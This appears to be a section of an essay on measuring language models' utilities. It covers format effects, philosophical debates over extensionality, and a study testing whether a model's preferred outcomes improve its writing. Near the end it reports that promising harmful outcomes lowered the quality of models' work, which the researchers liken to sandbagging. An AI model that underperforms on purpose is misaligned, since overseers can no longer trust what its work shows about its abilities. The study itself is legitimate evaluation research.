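An experimenter could remove the hint by telling the model that a computer chose at random between writing "30%" and "3 in 10". If the model still chose differently, the wording wouldn't justify the difference, though a habit learned from text in which the wording was informative might explain it.

### Can "30%" and "3 in 10" be different options?

Some philosophers hold that people choose options under a description, so an equivalent description can give them a different object to choose. Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud, in *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality*, treat framing effects as failures of extensionality, a condition Arrow took from logic, and defend those where the choice of wording conveys relevant information. Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Framing-Effects*, cites the philosopher Frederic Schick in support of calling these effects "intensional", the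 logician's word for contexts where replacing an expression with an equivalent one can make a true statement false.

José Luis Bermúdez argued in a 2020 book that a rational person can look at a problem from more than one perspective and value it differently from each. For example, suppose a programme will save 200 of 600 people from a disease, so that 400 will die. "It's good that 200 people will be saved" sounds reasonable, but "it's good that 400 people will die" doesn't. *Against extensionality*, which presents his case, defends only some framing effects.

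Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that the argument rests on a confusion between preferences over outcomes and preferences over aspects of outcomes. Someone can welcome the 200 survivors, mourn the 400 deaths and still have a single attitude to the programme. McKenzie and colleagues add that Bermúdez applies his theory to self-control, fairness and cooperation but doesn't use it to explain simple framing effects in risky choices.

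*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs a more general problem that the philosopher John Broome raised in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, so they aren't transitive. Maurice explains that staying home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different options, he has four options and the cycle disappears.

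Broome objects that if an agent may split options as finely as it likes, every set of choices is transitive, so the axiom excludes nothing.

Two formats can imply different utilities for the same amount of money. Suppose a model is indifferent between a sure $5 and a "30% chance" of $20, but when the chance is written as a frequency, it is indifferent only at "4 in 10". With u($0) = 0 and u($20) = 1, percentages give u($5) = 0.30 and frequencies give 0.40. One could remove the conflict by treating $20 won in a frequency lottery as a different prize, with its own utility v. If losing has utility 0 in both formats, then 0.40 × v = 0.30, so v = 0.75.

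This first split can still be tested, but its prediction is absurd. A "10 in 10" chance of $20 would have a utility of only 0.75, so the model should turn it down for any sure amount with a higher utility. Unless its utility curve is very oddly shaped, $17 would be enough. A model that takes the "10 in 10" ticket over such an amount refutes the proposal. One could save the proposal by splitting again, so that $20 won at "4 in 10" differs from $20 won at "10 in 10". But then every ticket has its own utility and no choice could count against the theory, which is Broome's emptiness problem.

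Broome offers two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to let an agent treat other outcomes as different too, but require indifference between them. Under either remedy, nothing justifies a preference between "30%" and "3 in 10" when the prize, the draw and the chance are the same. A preference could be justified if one of the lotteries used a deck whose dealer might cheat.

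The remedies also help with some findings about models. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) reports that a minor change in the prompt often reverses a model's choice. In one set of prompts, a model first says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Later it decides whether a car should swerve away from five pedestrians and hit two other people. A model can accept the first trade and reject the second without contradicting itself, because the number of deaths rises from one to two as the wording changes.

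Mamou thinks Broome asks too much. He argues that decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures whatever matters to the agent, so it can't be used to judge descriptions. The philosopher James Dreier suggests finding out what matters to the agent by checking whether a further preference supports the split. Mamou objects that this can require comparisons nobody could face, such as "home instead of Rome" against mountaineering. With formats, however, an experimenter can easily set up the comparison by offering a "30% chance" of $20 against a "3 in 10 chance" of $20.10. A model that consistently gives up the 10 cents, whichever option is listed first, would have an odd but real preference for percentages. If it takes the extra money, there is no sign that the format matters to it.

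### Are format effects just mistakes?

A model might have one utility for $40 and still choose differently across formats because it sometimes makes mistakes in getting from the text to a choice. Similarly, someone who writes 7 × 8 = 54 has made a slip, and we wouldn't infer from it that they follow different rules of multiplication.

Tversky and Kahneman's work contains a good example of such a slip. They gave 150 people two decisions to make together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain with the risky loss was the choice of 73%, and only 3% picked the opposite combination. Added up, these are the combinations:

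| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens, and people always chose it when they saw the combined figures. It would be strange to say that they had preferred $240 to $250 when they saw the figures separately. We can say that the combined format is better here without knowing anyone's utility, because we only need to assume that people want more money.

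Most format effects don't come with such a clear verdict. In the $40 example, the researcher needs a reason to trust one format over the other, and several obvious reasons fail:

- **Closeness to expected value.** This assumes the answer, since it classifies a cautious model's caution as a mistake.
- **Coherence.** The researcher could pick the format in which choices best satisfy transitivity and independence. But a model can do equally well in both formats.
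- **Reflection.** The researcher could show the model its conflicting answers and ask which one it stands by. That question is another prompt, with a wording of its own.
- **Feedback.** Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The penalties may have removed mistakes, or they may have taught people a new preference. Training a model on such feedback raises the same doubt.

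Reflection doesn't always lead people to treat two wordings as the same problem, either. Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as the same problem if the chooser would agree on reflection that they are. McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments by Deborah Frisch with people who had answered the disease problem differently in its two wordings. In one experiment, 69% of them said afterwards that both wordings deserved the same answer, but in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues also asked participants to rate ground beef labelled "85% lean" and "15% fat". Of these participants, 45% rated the two differently, but when everyone saw the labels side by side, only 15% changed an answer.

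A better test is to hold the prize constant and vary only the chance. Any agent that wants $20, whatever its attitude to risk, should choose a "9 in 150" chance of it over a "17 in 340" chance, because the first is 6% and the second is 5%. If a model picks the lower chance 1% of the time with percentages and 20% of the time with awkward frequencies, the researcher has reason to trust the model's choices with percentages more, without assuming anything about its utility for money.

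The test can't help if the model reads both formats perfectly and its utilities still differ, because calling either one a mistake would then only mean that they disagree. Slovic describes a similar impasse with people. He and his colleagues found that nearly two thirds of preference reversals occurred because people priced the riskier bet above an amount of cash that they would have chosen over it. He calls this "overpricing", but warns that the label doesn't mean that the choice shows the true preference and the price is biased. Some older models stated the right expected value and then chose against it, which suggests that the same impasse can arise with models.

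### A utility with a range and a tolerance

Perhaps invariance doesn't have to be all or nothing. Let u_f(x) be the utility of x measured in format f, with the same zero and unit in every format, and let F be a set of formats. A researcher could ascribe a utility to the model over F, with tolerance ε, if

|u_f(x) − u_g(x)| ≤ ε for every amount x and every pair of formats f and g in F.

For the $40 in the example, a tolerance of 0.10 covers both percentages and decks. The choices would support a reported value of "0.55, give or take 0.05, in these two formats". A researcher could still predict from it that the model takes the $40 over a 45% chance and gambles when the chance is 65%.

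McKenzie and colleagues argue that such imprecision can be rational. Expected utility theory assumes completeness, which implies that a person has an exact cash value for everything. But someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. Having no preference between the hat and $15 differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would take the money if it rose by a cent, while someone with no preference might still have none if it rose by a dollar. When a person has no preference, something arbitrary has to determine the choice, and if the wording does so, neither option is worse than the other. A model's utility for $40 could likewise be the whole interval from 0.50 to 0.60.

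A gap can cost the agent money, though. On the power curves fitted to the $40 example earlier, a 55% chance of $100 is worth about $45 to the model as a percentage and about $34 as a deck. A trader could sell the model the ticket described as a percentage, buy it back described as a deck, and make up to $11 each time. McKenzie and colleagues note that a rational agent with incomplete preferences must let its earlier choices constrain its later ones, which would stop the trader. A model that sees each offer in a new conversation, with no record of the others, can't use its earlier choices this way.

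The tolerance view is also easy to abuse, because the researcher picks the formats. If the researcher leaves out the deck, the same model's utility for $40 is exactly 0.50. Almost any model will look precise over a narrow enough range of formats, so researchers must choose the range and the tolerance to suit the purpose of the measurement, and fix both in advance. Testing percentages alone may be enough for a model that will only ever read percentages, but not for predicting what a model does when nobody states a chance. Even so, this view lets researchers report something true when a model reads every format correctly and its choices still differ.

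### Passing every test by arithmetic

The most consistent recent models seem to rank lotteries roughly by expected value when the sums are small. If a model that ranks them this way reads the chances correctly, its measured utility for money is a straight line in every format. A spreadsheet that multiplies each prize by its chance and prints the larger product would have the same straight line without wanting money, so the line alone doesn't show that a model wants money.

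Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility only summarizes choices, so the spreadsheet has one too. But most people hope that measuring a model's utilities will tell them what the model will do when nobody is asking it to pick A or B.

Arithmetic is harder to use when prizes have no number attached. A model can't multiply 30% by a kayak, so if it treated a 30% chance of a kayak the same way in every format, it couldn't be calculating with the stated payoffs. But consistent choices may still come from a simple rule. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and the utility of saving members of a given religion, nationality or species rose almost perfectly with the number saved. A model that simply preferred the larger number would produce the same pattern. That preference can't explain all the results, because most policies don't come with numbers to compare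 in this way, and accuracy for policies still averaged 92%.

### Do the preferred outcomes motivate the models?

Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition tests whether a consistent ranking has any influence on a model's behaviour outside the choices that produced it.

Each model wrote its essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations in pairs. The two prompts in a pair differed only in the outcome that the sponsor would fund if the piece won. One outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. There were 75 pairs for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four kinds of outcome, or 8,400 pairs in total.

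A panel of three other models judged which piece was better. The judges didn't see the sponsor's promise, they read each pair in both orders, and they could declare a tie. Zhou and Ackerman ran four more comparisons in the same way. The table shows what percentage of the time the piece written under the first condition won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
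|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| High-ranked outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

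The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome. The plea for effort reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

The other comparisons and checks rule out some simple explanations. The plea improved on the children's hospital prompt and the high-ranked outcomes didn't, so the models weren't already doing their best. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On a set of programming problems, they solved 57.7% with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none.

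Zhou and Ackerman's explanation is that choices between outcomes reveal evaluations, which needn't act as incentives. The two usually go together in people and other animals, but Zhou and Ackerman suggest that the method isn't finding desires in these models. They infer that a preference that looks misaligned, such as valuing some nationalities above others, isn't necessarily a safety concern. They also suggest that the models may lack the feelings that accompany such preferences in people.

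The harmful outcomes complicate this explanation because promising them did affect the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, and they liken the result to sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The result could come from a trained aversion to helping with harm, or from a utility that influences the writing only when an outcome is bad enough. The harmful outcomes didn't come from the models' fitted rankings, so the comparison can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

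A similar question applies to the good outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs by the difference in utility between the two outcomes. The win rate did not rise steadily with the difference, but it was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of pairs with the largest differences. That group had about 390 untied pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the result is worth repeating with extreme outcomes only.

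More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, which makes any remaining effect look small. Even at the top of the 95% interval, the high-ranked outcome would have won about 25% of all pairs and lost about 21%.

An incentive also works only if the model believes in it. A model that thinks the sponsor is fictional has no reason to try harder, whatever it values, just as a low price for a horse ticket may reflect doubt about the horse. Choosing between two outcomes doesn't require such a belief, and neither does responding to the plea for effort. The plea may have worked partly as a request for more text, since it lengthened the essays by about 17 words and the incident reports by about 66, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces.

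Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and that other preferences or settings might give a different result. Their statement that these preferences "affirmatively do not" serve as incentives is therefore too strong for the evidence. They also cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted utility may therefore help predict what a model recommends or refuses to do, even if it doesn't predict how well it performs tasks.
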